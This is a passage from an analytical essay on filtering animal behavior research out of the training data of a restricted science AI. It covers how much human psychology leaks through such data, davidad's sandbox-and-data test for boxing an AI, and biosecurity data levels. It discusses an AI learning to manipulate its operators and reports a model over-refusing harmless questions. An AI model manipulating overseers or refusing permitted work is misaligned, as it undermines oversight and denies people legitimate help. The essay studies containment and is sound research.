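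Knowledge of people is also spread more widely than knowledge of viruses. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise facts found in a small part of the training text, and less well for tendencies such as rudeness that don't depend on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) similarly concludes that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviors. A filter might therefore keep out published findings on sunk costs but do little about a tendency to flatter, which a system could learn from its users' approval.

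It is also uncertain how far these results extend to the largest models, since none of the models tested had more than about 5 billion parameters. Filtering became more effective with size in the experiments of Rathi and Radford and of Roland and colleagues, but document filtering showed no such trend in *DETER*. Rathi and Radford warn that a sufficiently capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that the filter misses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists this as an open question, along with whether dangerous abilities can arise from data that passed a filter, a more general form of the worry about rat experiments.

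Before building a filter, developers could ask several biologists and psychologists to mark the passages about people in the same hundred papers. The reviewers would probably agree on passages about gamblers and dog owners. If they disagreed on many of the sentences about fear and trust, the developers would have no reliable labels for training a classifier.

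## What biology loses without behavioral science

Developers who don't trust a filter could leave out research on behavior and keep the rest of organismal biology. That would remove the rat experiments along with the remarks about gamblers. It would also remove facts that other biologists depend on, because they often can't explain an animal's body, population size or evolutionary history without knowing how it behaves.

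### Tinbergen's four questions

In 1963, Niko Tinbergen, who had moved the pine cones around the wasp's nest, set out four questions that biologists can ask about any behavior. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, sorts them into two pairs. Mechanism and development are about how the behavior comes about in an individual, while function and evolution are about why the species has it. The song of a male zebra finch shows the difference:

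| Question | What it asks | Answer for the finch |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanism | What in the body produces the behavior? | Certain brain areas control the muscles of the vocal organ |
| Development | How does the behavior arise during a lifetime? | Young males copy an adult, often their father |
| Function | How does it help the animal survive or reproduce? | Males court females with it |
| Evolution | How did it change over the history of the species? | Songbirds in general learn their songs, so the finch probably inherited this ability from a common ancestor |

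*Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* points out that a behavior's mechanism affects its drawbacks and limits, and that its function helps explain how the mechanism evolved. A physiologist who knew nothing about courtship could describe a finch's song muscles but could not explain their function.

The four questions also apply to people. *An "Eight Perspectives" framework to describe complex psychobehavioral phenomena* recommends them as a starting point for human psychology. A restricted science AI that learned them would have a way to organize facts about people, but it wouldn't learn those facts from the questions.

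### Lizards in the shade and birds with long tails

A lizard produces little heat of its own, so it controls its temperature mainly by moving between sun and shade. In 2010, Barry Sinervo and colleagues compared old and new surveys of 48 lizard species at 200 sites in Mexico and found that 12% of the local populations had disappeared since 1975. They thought the heat had caused this indirectly, by making lizards shelter from the sun for so much of the breeding season that they had too little time to feed. An AI that knew only the temperature at which a lizard dies might have judged many of these sites safe.

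Shade can also slow evolution, since a lizard that can get out of the sun is under less pressure to evolve heat tolerance. Other behavior speeds it up. In sexual selection, a trait spreads because it helps an animal win mates, even if it makes survival harder. Malte Andersson tested this in Kenya on long-tailed widowbirds, whose males have tails about half a meter long. He shortened some males' tails, glued extra feathers onto others, and reported in 1982 that the males with lengthened tails attracted the most new nests to their territories. The tail would be hard to explain without knowing what females prefer.

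### Flying foxes and Hendra virus

Flying foxes, which are large fruit bats, carry Hendra virus without becoming noticeably ill. Horses can catch it when they graze where infected bats have fed, and people catch it from horses. The virus kills about three-quarters of infected horses. By 2022, it had killed four of the seven people known to have caught it. Australian authorities have recorded 90 outbreaks since 1994, according to *Natural Hendra Virus Infections in Captive Australian Black Flying Foxes, Queensland, Australia*.

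In *Pathogen spillover driven by rapid changes in bat ecology*, Eby, Peel and colleagues (2022) investigated why the virus began reaching horses more often. They combined records from 1996 to 2020 on the bats' roosts, the land around them, the climate and infections in horses. Beekeepers' records helped them identify when nectar had run short.

The bats used to travel hundreds of kilometers, following the flowering of eucalyptus trees. When food ran short, they split into small groups near gardens and farms for a few weeks, then moved on. From about 2003, more of them stayed. The number of roosts in the study area tripled by 2020, and the researchers counted 40 transmissions to horses, compared with none from 1996 to 2002. Meanwhile, the bats were losing the forests that fed them in winter. In one part of the study area, nearly a third of the winter habitat that remained in 1996 was gone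 by 2018.

Food shortages occurred throughout the 25 years, but the early ones didn't lead to any detected infections in horses. An AI with data on the climate and the virus but not on behavior could find that similar weather became dangerous only after 2003, but it would have trouble explaining why.

Eby and colleagues built a statistical model of the whole sequence. The risk was highest when bats fed on farmland in the winter after a food shortage and no mass flowering drew them away. In those conditions, a roost's estimated chance of causing an infection was between 1.4% and 12.6%, compared with 0% to 2.6% when there was a mass flowering. The model also correctly identified which of the 25 years had a cluster of three or more infections. But 25 years is a small sample, and nobody can yet predict the flowering. In 2020, conditions pointed to a cluster until trees flowered in July and attracted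 more than 200,000 bats, and no winter infections followed. Eby and colleagues therefore suggest restoring winter-flowering forests.

The behavioral knowledge here is where bats roost and feed, and when they move. Researchers can get much of it by tracking animals. Giles, Eby and colleagues tracked 37 grey-headed flying foxes for *Environmental drivers of spatiotemporal foraging intensity in fruit bats* (2018). Bats may well learn which gardens have fruit, but the model doesn't depend on how they learn, and it contains almost nothing about human minds.

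### Sterile males that have to find mates

To control some insect pests, technicians rear huge numbers of males, sterilize them and release them. A wild female that mates with one of them produces no offspring. The method fails if females avoid the sterile males, so researchers measure how well these males compete. If S is the number of sterile males, W the number of wild males and c the competitiveness of a sterile male, then the share of matings that are sterile is

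cS / (cS + W).

If sterile males compete for mates as well as wild males do (c = 1), nine sterile males for every wild one make 90% of matings sterile. If they are only a quarter as competitive (c = 0.25), the share falls to 69%, and technicians would need 36 sterile males for every wild one to get back to 90%.

*CRISPR-mediated germline mutagenesis for genetic sterilization of Anopheles gambiae males* reports a test on mosquitoes that spread malaria. The researchers put 90 males without testes and 10 ordinary males in cages with 100 females. These cages produced 83% fewer larvae than cages with only ordinary males. The researchers calculated that females were about four times as likely to mate with an ordinary male as with one without testes, which makes c roughly 0.25. With that value, the formula gives a reduction of only about 69%, so the females may also have laid fewer eggs, or the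 estimate of competitiveness may be too low.

Researchers study courtship to improve these odds. Male *Aedes aegypti* mosquitoes respond to the sound of a female's wingbeats, and *Deafness due to loss of a TRPV channel eliminates mating behavior* suggests that more sensitive hearing might make sterile males more competitive. In *Effect of Schinus areira L. Essential Oil on Attraction, Reproductive Behavior*, researchers exposed sterile male fruit flies to a plant oil for 90 minutes, then had them compete with wild males for wild females. Laboratory breeding may also matter, because many generations in cages could favor males that court well only there. The sterile males in *Application of Sterile Insect Technique (SIT) for Aedes albopictus* came from the 39th generation raised in captivity.

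Sterile males can work outdoors too. *Sterile Insect Technique (SIT) field trial targeting the suppression of Aedes albopictus* describes a 2019 trial in Greece in which researchers released about 2,500 sterile males per hectare each week, and the density of mosquito eggs fell by up to 78%. The releases were part of a wider pest control strategy, so they may not explain the whole drop. This research requires knowledge of courtship and mate choice, such as the fact that a mosquito listens for wingbeats, which wouldn't help anyone manipulate a person. It doesn't require knowledge of learning or of what one animal understands about another.

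### Teaching animals before their release

Reintroducing animals to the wild often requires knowledge of how they learn. The northern quoll, a small Australian marsupial, dies if it eats a cane toad, a poisonous species that people brought to Australia in 1935. In 2010, Stephanie O'Donnell, Jonathan Webb and Richard Shine reported that they had fed young captive quolls dead toads containing a chemical that causes nausea. After release, the trained quolls survived longer than untrained ones. The training relies on taste aversion, which Garcia and Koelling studied in rats and which people also have.

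Whooping cranes need to learn from others. Conservationists who raised cranes in captivity led the young birds from Wisconsin to Florida behind an ultralight aircraft on their first autumn migration. The birds made later journeys without the aircraft. Using eight years of tracking data, Thomas Mueller and colleagues reported in 2013 that groups with a seven-year-old bird strayed 38% less from the direct route than groups of only one-year-olds. The groups weren't randomly assigned, but the result suggests that young cranes keep learning the route from experienced ones, which supports releasing young birds where they can join older ones.

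An AI that knew nothing about learning could still choose a suitable habitat for quolls or cranes. It couldn't design the training.

### Cows that eat less

A sick cow often changes its behavior before anyone notices other symptoms. In a 2007 study, Julie Huzzey and colleagues recorded the feeding of dairy cows around calving. They compared 12 cows that developed severe metritis, an infection of the uterus, with 23 that stayed healthy. Each 10-minute reduction in daily feeding time during the week before calving was associated with 1.72 times the odds of severe metritis. A cow that fed for 30 minutes less a day would have about five times the odds, since 1.72³ is 5.1. If one cow in ten normally got the disease, her risk would rise from 10% to about 36%. These figures are rough because the study had only 12 severe cases.

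The cows that later fell ill also got into fewer fights at the feed bins, so some knowledge of social behavior helps with diagnosis. But feeding time alone is a useful warning sign, and using it requires no theory of learning or social understanding.

Pain is hard to measure. In 2000, T. C. Danbury and colleagues let chickens choose between two feeds of different colors, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds, and the lamest ate the largest share. This is better evidence of pain than a limp, which could also come from a stiff joint. The test works only because the birds can learn which color brings relief, so an AI without research on learning and reward couldn't interpret the result.

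### How much of biology is about behavior

Counting journals understates how much biologists study behavior, because ecologists also publish on it outside behavior journals. Of the 375 ecology and evolution journals in Pollo and Kasumovic's analysis that weren't limited to particular organisms, 16, or 4%, were behavior journals. *As human societies urbanize, so does ecology* classified research on urban vertebrates from 2001 to 2021 and put 14% of it under behavior and cognition. Another 22% was about habitat use and movement, so the share rises to 36% if those count as behavior.

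Ord, Martins and colleagues (2005) collected 42,836 records from 25 journals for *Trends in animal behaviour research (1968–2002)*. By their counts, five journals devoted mainly to learning published 13% of these papers, while four journals on hormones, physiology and the brain published 42%. Both figures are approximate measures of their subjects, because these journals also include some research on people and papers on learning appear elsewhere. They suggest that excluding all behavior research would remove far more than excluding only research on learning.

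Funding follows a similar pattern. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) call for proposals *Division of Integrative Organismal Systems Core Programs* offered about $70 million a year for organismal biology, with behavior as one of five areas. In August 2026, NSF's *BIO Newsletter* (2026) announced a broader replacement, *Core Research in Biological Sciences (BIO Core)*, in which about $280 million covers the topics of 17 older programs, including behavior. NSF doesn't give a separate amount for behavior in either call.

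Any such amount would leave out projects that use behavior only as a measurement, because NSF directs those to other programs. A researcher might test an Alzheimer's drug by checking whether mice remember their way through a maze. According to the same page, understanding human behavior isn't a specific goal of the behavior program, although NSF will consider projects that compare people with other animals.

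### Tools that work from sound and video

An AI might recover some of the lost knowledge from recordings of animals. *NatureLM-audio* (Robinson, Miron and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that answers written questions about animal sounds, such as which species is calling. When tested on 200 species that were missing from the animal recordings it was trained on, the model named the right one 34% of the time, compared with 0.5% for guessing.

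NatureLM-audio contains a lot of knowledge about people because its developers, like Centaur's, built it on the language model Llama 3.1. They also trained it on human speech and music, including recordings of up to four people talking at once. A version trained with the speech and music could tell whether a recording contained one zebra finch or several 67.7% of the time, while a version trained without them was right 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The model probably learned from the speech how to separate overlapping voices, a skill that wouldn't help much in manipulating people. Llama's training on human writing is a far bigger concern for a restricted science AI.

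A model needs more than knowledge of human sound to identify animals. *BEANS-Next and ROOTS* (Plachouras, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) tested general audio models on a set of bird recordings. Qwen3-Omni named the right species 1.2% of the time on average, while a newer version of NatureLM-audio was right 57% of the time. For further training, the researchers assembled ROOTS, a collection of 44 million pairs of text and audio. They used a general language model to turn field notes into questions and answers, and to describe pictures of sounds. So a developer who trained a restricted AI on ROOTS instead of behavior papers would still have to check what that language model had added.

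Google's *DolphinGemma* describes a model with about 400 million parameters for studying dolphin sounds. Software converts a recording into a sequence of units, and the model learns which units tend to follow others, much as a language model does with words. Because it works with sounds, it doesn't need sentences about people. But people chose what to record and labeled the recordings, so the model only partly has the advantage of "not having a human perspective," which one speaker attributes to AI in Scientific American's *Building an LLM for Dolphin Chatter*.

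Video tracking needs even less. DeepLabCut, which Alexander Mathis, Mackenzie Mathis and colleagues introduced in 2018, learns to track an animal's body parts after a person marks them in about 200 video frames, and it outputs a list of their positions. But the researchers adapted it from software for tracking people, and the same method would work on a video of someone's face or hands. Developers could run the tracker separately and give the science AI only the animals' positions.

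Recordings can't replace all of the research on behavior, however. A tracker could record that a cow spent 30 fewer minutes at the feed bin, but the AI would need veterinary records or papers to learn that she might be ill.

### All behavior, or only some of it

Developers could exclude only research on learning, reward and social cognition, meaning how animals understand and respond to one another. They would lose much less:

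| Subject | Loss without any behavioral research | Loss without learning, reward and social cognition |
|---|---|---|
| Lizards and climate | How lizards avoid heat, and what it costs them | Almost nothing |
| Sexual selection | Most of the evidence on mate choice | Learned songs and preferences |
| Hendra virus | Why food shortages became dangerous | Possibly why bats return to the same gardens |
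| Sterile insects | Whether released males can win mates | Very little |
| Reintroduction | Training, and the choice of companions for release | Nearly as much |
| Livestock health | Early warnings from feeding, and tests for pain | Tests in which animals choose a painkiller |

Biology is hard to separate from behavioral science because much of what animals do involves learning and reward. An ecologist who records that a bat keeps returning to a fruit tree is observing the effect of a reward, even if the paper never mentions learning. A strict rule against behavioral science would exclude a good deal of ordinary ecology. A looser rule could keep records of the bat's movements but remove experiments on how rewards change choices.

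Medicine would lose something under either version. Researchers who develop drugs for pain, addiction or memory loss often have to test whether a drug changes an animal's behavior, and many of those tests involve learning. An AI could still propose a molecule that reaches the brain, but it would have trouble judging from the animal tests whether the drug worked. Excluding the studies of how dogs respond to pointing or laughter would hardly affect this work.

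### The case that a science AI wouldn't need it

Someone who wants an AI for molecules, materials or crops could reply that none of this matters much. Hubinger's examples of valuable work for STEM AI were protein folding and nanotechnology. NSF's description of BIO Core partly supports this view. The past successes it cites include gene editing, a method for copying DNA and protein structure prediction, none of which came from animal behavior research. Most of its priority areas are molecular or cellular, although they also include the neural basis of cognition and behavior.

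This argument is convincing for molecules and materials. Without behavioral research, an AI that designs battery electrodes would lose nothing, and one that predicts protein structures would lose almost nothing. Developers of such systems can exclude it without first settling how much it reveals about people.

The argument is weaker for crops, because farmers need some insects to pollinate them and have to control others that eat them. *Evaluation of the Sterile Insect Technique*, for example, tests sterile males against the melon fly, a crop pest. An AI could breed a drought-resistant melon without knowing how the fly mates, but it couldn't plan the release of sterile males. Its developers could leave that job to entomologists or to another AI.

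Past successes are also an unreliable guide to what a broad science AI will need. In the same document, NSF supports research "whose most important applications cannot yet be foreseen". Ecologists studied flying foxes' movements for decades before anyone identified Hendra virus, and they would have had no reason to consider that work essential to preventing disease in horses.

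## Rules for admitting behavioral science, compared

Developers of a broad science AI can't foresee which animal studies it will need, so they need a general rule for choosing. They could exclude everything on behavior, or sort the research by species, subject or type of data. They could also delete the statements about people and keep the rest, or keep everything.

### Six possible rules

Nobody has tried these rules on a real collection of papers, so the grades in the table are judgments. They assume that developers apply each rule reasonably well.

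- Leakage is low if the AI would get only scattered hints about people. It is medium if the AI would get learning rules that also describe people, or many plain statements about them. It is high if the AI would get the results of research on people.
- Loss is low if biologists would hardly notice it, and medium if several fields would lose a method or an explanation. It is high if most explanations that depend on what animals do would disappear.
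- Difficulty is low if a simple program could apply the rule, and medium if a trained classifier could settle most cases. It is high if experts would often disagree.

| Rule | Leakage | Loss | Difficulty | A paper it would misclassify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude all research on behavior | Low | High | Medium | Eby and colleagues on Hendra virus: excluded, though it is mostly about where bats feed |
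| Exclude primates and domestic animals | Medium | Medium | Low | Huzzey and colleagues on sick cows: excluded, though it is mostly about feeding times |
| Exclude learning, reward and social cognition | Low | Medium | High | Dodman and colleagues on problem behavior in dogs: admitted, along with data on their owners' personalities |
| Admit papers with statements about people removed | Medium | Low | High | Herrnstein on pigeons: admitted, along with a formula that also fits posting on Instagram |
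| Admit only raw recordings and movement data | Low | High | Medium | Andersson on widowbirds' tails: excluded, though it says nothing about people |
| Admit everything | High | Low | Low | Lit and colleagues on detection dogs: admitted, though it shows how to mislead their handlers |

A ban on all behavioral research is hard to apply because many papers, including a lot of drug research, use behavior only to measure something else. Developers who filter by journal will keep these papers, while those who filter by content will also remove a good deal of pharmacology.

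Sorting by species is much easier, because researchers name the species in their methods even when they leave it out of the title. But laboratory rats and pigeons are domesticated, so developers have to decide whether they count as "domestic". If they do, the rule removes most of the classic research on learning. The grades above are based on taking "domestic" to mean pets and farm animals, which keeps that research. A program that classes humans as primates would also drop papers that test people alongside animals, which is probably what the developers want.

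The subject rule comes closest to removing what a manipulator could use, but someone has to judge what each paper is about. A female widowbird that prefers males with long tails is responding to another animal, but it isn't obvious whether that counts as social cognition. The survey of dog owners is admitted because it is mainly about dogs that misbehave.

Removing statements about people preserves more biology than any other rule except admitting everything. But even a perfect filter would leave in the learning rules that people share with rats, and the tested filters are far from perfect.

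Admitting only raw recordings would keep out most of the prose, but "raw" is hard to define. A log of when a rat pressed a lever and when it got food is a record of movement, and Castro and colleagues used a search to find rules that predict choices in data much like that. Developers would have to exclude logs from experiments or accept more leakage. A tracking collar on a pet dog also records when its owner takes it for a walk. This rule loses less than a ban on all behavioral research, since the AI would still know where the bats went.

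Admitting everything makes sense when the AI's safety doesn't depend on ignorance, as in Bengio's design for a predictor without goals.

Developers can also combine rules. They could admit recordings of wild animals, exclude papers on learning, reward and social cognition, and delete statements about people from the remaining papers. A good filter would then remove the dog owners' personality scores. The AI would still lose the method for training quolls to avoid toads and the experiments in which lame chickens choose a painkiller.

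### davidad's stricter standard

David Dalrymple, a safety researcher who writes as davidad, proposed a much stricter test in *Side-channels*, a short post from 2022. It considers how to stop an AI built for one task from learning particular facts about human psychology, virology or biochemistry. The developers should train it only on inputs that would be just as likely in a very different universe. In davidad's example, the AI's builders there are "octopus minds made of organosilicon where atoms obey the Bohr model". (Organosilicon compounds contain bonds between carbon and silicon. The Bohr model is an outdated picture of the atom, with electrons in fixed orbits.)

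The proposal also requires a sandbox without a clock, a network connection or any source of randomness. The program inside then always gives the same result for the same inputs. That result can't depend on facts about the outside world that aren't in the inputs, so the developers only have to control the data.

Bayes' rule shows why equal likelihood matters. Let H be the hypothesis that people built the AI in our universe, A the hypothesis that the octopus minds built it in theirs, and x the training data. Then

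P(H | x) / P(A | x) = [P(x | H) / P(x | A)] × [P(H) / P(A)].

If the data are equally likely in both universes, the ratio in the first brackets is 1, and the AI learns nothing about which universe it is in. A fact that is twice as likely in our universe doubles the odds that the AI is in ours. Ten independent facts of that kind multiply the odds by 1,024, which raises an even chance to 99.9%.

According to davidad, a program that learns Go by playing against itself passes the test, though perhaps only approximately, since people chose the rules and the 19-by-19 board. A simulation of randomly shaped objects moving under Newton's laws would be more useful to engineers but riskier. Large collections of web pages and videos clearly fail the test.

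Nearly all data on Earth's animals fail too. A digger wasp has a carbon-based body with six legs, inherited from ancestors that lived only on Earth. Even a list of the wasp's positions reflects Earth's gravity, air and 24-hour day. The finches' beaks and the lizards' body temperatures fail for similar reasons. The proteins in Hubinger's main example of useful work for STEM AI also fail, because life elsewhere might not use the same amino acids.

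Some theories about animals could be admitted, such as McNally and Jackson's model of deception, which a developer could simulate with random numbers. Choosing that model would still reveal that the developer cares about cheating.

Data can therefore fail the test without revealing much about human minds. A weaker test, which davidad does not propose, would keep Earth's physics and animals and change only the builders, perhaps to some intelligent bird. Most data on wasps would then pass. So would many data on rats, because rats learn the same way no matter who built the AI, although birds might have chosen different experiments. Leakage from the rat data would depend on what else the AI knew. An AI that knew everything about rats, but not that its operators were mammals, would have little reason to apply that knowledge to them, though almost any biology textbook would supply the missing fact.

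A follow-up post, *I've updated towards AI boxing being surprisingly easy*, predicts that this approach would leave an AI no chance of learning virology from other data and would not reduce its performance. The prediction about performance is plausible for the sandbox but not for the data. An engineer who wants an AI to design a faster computer chip has to tell it what existing factories can make, and builders with different atoms would have different factories. An AI that passes davidad's test might be excellent at abstract optimization, but it couldn't do biology.

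### How biosecurity proposals grade data

Biosecurity researchers have also been deciding which biological data an AI should learn from, but their concern is weapons. Developers of two well-known models have already excluded some viral data: Evo 2's training genomes omit viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals, plants and fungi), and the training data for an open version of ESM3, a protein model, omits many viral proteins.

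Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern*, propose five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on what the data could teach an AI:

| Level | What an AI could learn from the data | Closest behavioral research |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other levels | Nearly all of it |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect eukaryotes | None |
| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics cross between species, survive outside a host or escape detection | Studies of which animals a virus can infect |
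| 3 | How viruses likely to infect people spread, cause illness or resist treatment | Records of sick laboratory animals, and of how fast a variant spreads among them |
| 4 | Which changes make viruses with pandemic potential spread more easily, cause worse illness or evade immunity | None |

Level 0 data would have no restrictions. Level 1 data would have managed access with logs, and Level 2 users would also have to prove who they are. At Level 3, someone would have to approve each use, and the data would stay in a secure computing environment. Level 4 would add screening in advance.

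The levels don't mention behavior, so research on it falls into Level 0 by default, together with human psychology. If researchers infected ferrets with different variants of a virus and recorded how much the animals moved, those records could count as Level 3 data, but only because of the virus. The study of flying foxes would be Level 0, while genetic sequences of the viruses they carry, with notes on what each part does, could be Level 3.

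More than 100 researchers endorsed controls on some biological data after the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the risks of genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) brought the idea to a wider scientific audience. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards*, which accompanies an interview with Jassi Pannu, a co-author of the proposal, estimates that the rules would restrict about 1% of biological data.

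Other proposals grade topics or tools. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), in *BioTIER*, wrote 542 questions to test whether AI models refuse dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones. They sorted the questions into three sets:

- 249 questions are on topics that developers should remove from training data and that models should refuse to discuss with general users.
- 149 are on research that models should discuss only with verified scientists.
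- 144 are on harmless topics that models should always discuss.

The harmless questions cover 24 themes, from immunology to protein engineering. None is animal behavior or ecology. The closest is probably parasitology, which includes how parasites interact with their hosts.

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets four risk levels for AI tools and describes how eight kinds of tool could be misused. None of the eight predicts what an animal will do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) sorts capabilities into tiers by what they could do, who could use them and how serious the consequences might be, and describes the tiers as a heuristic.

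None of these proposals covers behavior, which is reasonable given their purpose, but they can help someone design a rule that does. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for subjective decisions. They criticize existing policies for asking whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own levels use the same phrase. They indirectly acknowledge this problem by proposing that an independent board turn the levels into clear rules, for example by listing families of viruses. A board could also list animal species, but it would struggle to list every kind of experiment that reveals something about people.

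The biosecurity experts also disagree about how precise exclusion can be. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) says the main option is to exclude large swaths of data, whereas Bloomfield and colleagues hope to restrict only a narrow band. Even with detailed categories, models make mistakes. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in April 2026, wrongly refused 28 of BioTIER's 144 harmless questions, including 2 of the 6 on parasitology, and answered 20 of the 398 it should have refused. These are mistakes in answering questions, but a program that sorts papers could make similar ones.

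Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the data levels also depend on the assumption that data mainly give an AI abilities closely related to what the data describe. For example, a model should need data on human viruses to predict how human viruses behave. They say the levels would need revision if models could learn enough from other data. The assumption is less safe for psychology, where data on one species may describe a mechanism that another shares.

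### Where weapons hazard and entanglement conflict

Most behavioral research ranks low on weapons hazard, but some of it ranks high on entanglement. A study of how dog handlers respond to false information contains nothing about pathogens but could help someone manipulate people. By contrast, data on the mutations that help a virus enter cells could help someone make a weapon but contain almost no information about how people think.

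A developer who treated Level 0 as a list of safe training data would therefore admit every study of dogs, apes and human psychology. One who selected only for low entanglement would favor molecules and microbes, and might build an AI that knows little about people but a lot about pathogens. Such an AI would be worse at persuading its operators, but they could still misuse it. Using both lists would solve this but exclude more biology. davidad's test also excludes both virology and psychology, because it excludes nearly all of biology.

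The two hazards also need different controls. Biosecurity rules can let a vetted virologist use data that the public can't see. Vetting the user doesn't help with entanglement, because the AI learns the same things about people whoever uses it. A separate system may help with both. Bloomfield and colleagues recommend secure environments where approved scientists send their code to the data and receive only checked results. A restricted science AI could likewise send an analysis to a protected behavioral dataset and get back a single number, such as how far a bat flies to feed. The operators would have to check that the AI's requests weren't about the operators themselves.

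Sorting by keywords would confuse the two hazards. Neuroscientists sometimes inject tetrodotoxin, the poison in pufferfish, to silence part of a rat's brain during a learning experiment. BioTIER includes questions about tetrodotoxin because the US government regulates it. A filter that searched for "tetrodotoxin" might exclude the experiment as a weapons risk and miss what it reveals about learning.

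A few subjects rank high on both scales. BioTIER's most dangerous set includes searching for places vulnerable to attack, which depends partly on knowing where people gather.

### Subjects that rank low on both

Insect movement is a good candidate for admission under either ranking. Knowing how far a beetle flies in a day doesn't help anyone manipulate people, and it rarely helps anyone make a weapon. The main exception is insects that carry disease. During the Second World War, Japan's Unit 731 spread plague in China with infected fleas. Some insect research also reveals more about people than its subject suggests. In the automated searches for programs that predict choices, the fruit flies only walked toward one odor or another, but the programs for them tracked recent reward, as the programs for people did. Developers could admit records of insect movement in the wild and look more closely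 at those from experiments with rewards.

Plant ecology, which studies where plants grow and how they compete, seems even safer, though research on plant disease can be dangerous. BioTIER's most restricted set includes questions about serious crop pathogens and how they overcome a plant's resistance genes. The castor bean is also the source of ricin, a regulated poison. Plant research can also reveal human preferences, since a survey of garden plants is partly a record of what people like to look at. In 2014, Monica Gagliano and colleagues described learning in potted mimosas, which stopped folding their leaves after being dropped a short distance repeatedly. A filter for research on learning might remove that paper, although the paper would be a very poor guide to human psychology.

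Fossils also rank low on both scales, with two exceptions. Human fossils and stone tools are evidence about how people evolved, and work on old remains can recover the genes of past pathogens. Researchers reconstructed the 1918 influenza virus partly from preserved tissue, and BioTIER restricts questions about how to recreate such viruses.

Harmless soil bacteria are the hardest of these to judge. BioTIER classes nonpathogenic microbes as harmless, and studying them reveals nothing about human minds. But some methods for growing them in large quantities also work for dangerous bacteria, so a developer would have to judge the methods separately from the organisms.

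In all four subjects, the exceptions are narrow enough to list. Developers could admit these subjects by default and send a reviewer any papers on disease carriers, crop pathogens, human remains or large-scale production. That would be much harder for primate research, where almost any paper may contain facts relevant to people.

### How much a small leak matters

Strict exclusion is most attractive if the AI is extremely capable, because such a system might need only a few clues to understand human psychology. In the comments on *Side-channels*, one critic argued that each detail of how a computer stores numbers reveals a little about who built it, that these details add up, and that nobody knows how much information an AI would need. Research on animals could supply many more clues than these hardware details. Developers can also add papers later if the AI needs them, whereas removing knowledge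 from a trained model is difficult. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) similarly notes that nobody can recall dangerous biological data once they are on the open web.

Part of davidad's answer to the worry about hardware was that accidental clues are extremely rare. Comments on the post cite a rate of 0.2 to 20 memory errors per billion device-hours and estimate that training GPT-3 took one to three million device-hours. That implies between 0.0002 and 0.06 errors in the training run. Any error would also be random, so it would carry no useful information about life on Earth.

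This answer doesn't work for animal research, where the clues are neither rare nor random. A better reply is that an AI able to reconstruct human psychology from a few clues would also find them elsewhere, including in every question its operators asked. Excluding behavior papers would protect the operators only if they also restricted nearly everything else, which would make the AI more like a Go program than a scientist. Strict exclusion is more practical for a less capable system, but also less necessary, because that system would need more than a few clues. For example, knowing that people dislike losses wouldn't tell it what a particular operator was afraid of losing.

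The argument for admitting everything is that any scientific text already reveals a good deal about people. A few thousand papers on rats might add very little to what a system has learned about people from a million articles on chemistry and medicine, and excluding the rat papers would be a great loss for biology.

But chemistry papers don't cover when to reward someone or how to mislead a trained dog handler. Nobody has measured how much such knowledge adds, so the argument for admitting behavioral science is plausible but untested.

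It is also much weaker for an AI that learns mainly from measurements. Such a system might need a small collection of text to follow instructions. If its developers included a journal about dogs and their owners, that journal could supply most of the system's information about people.
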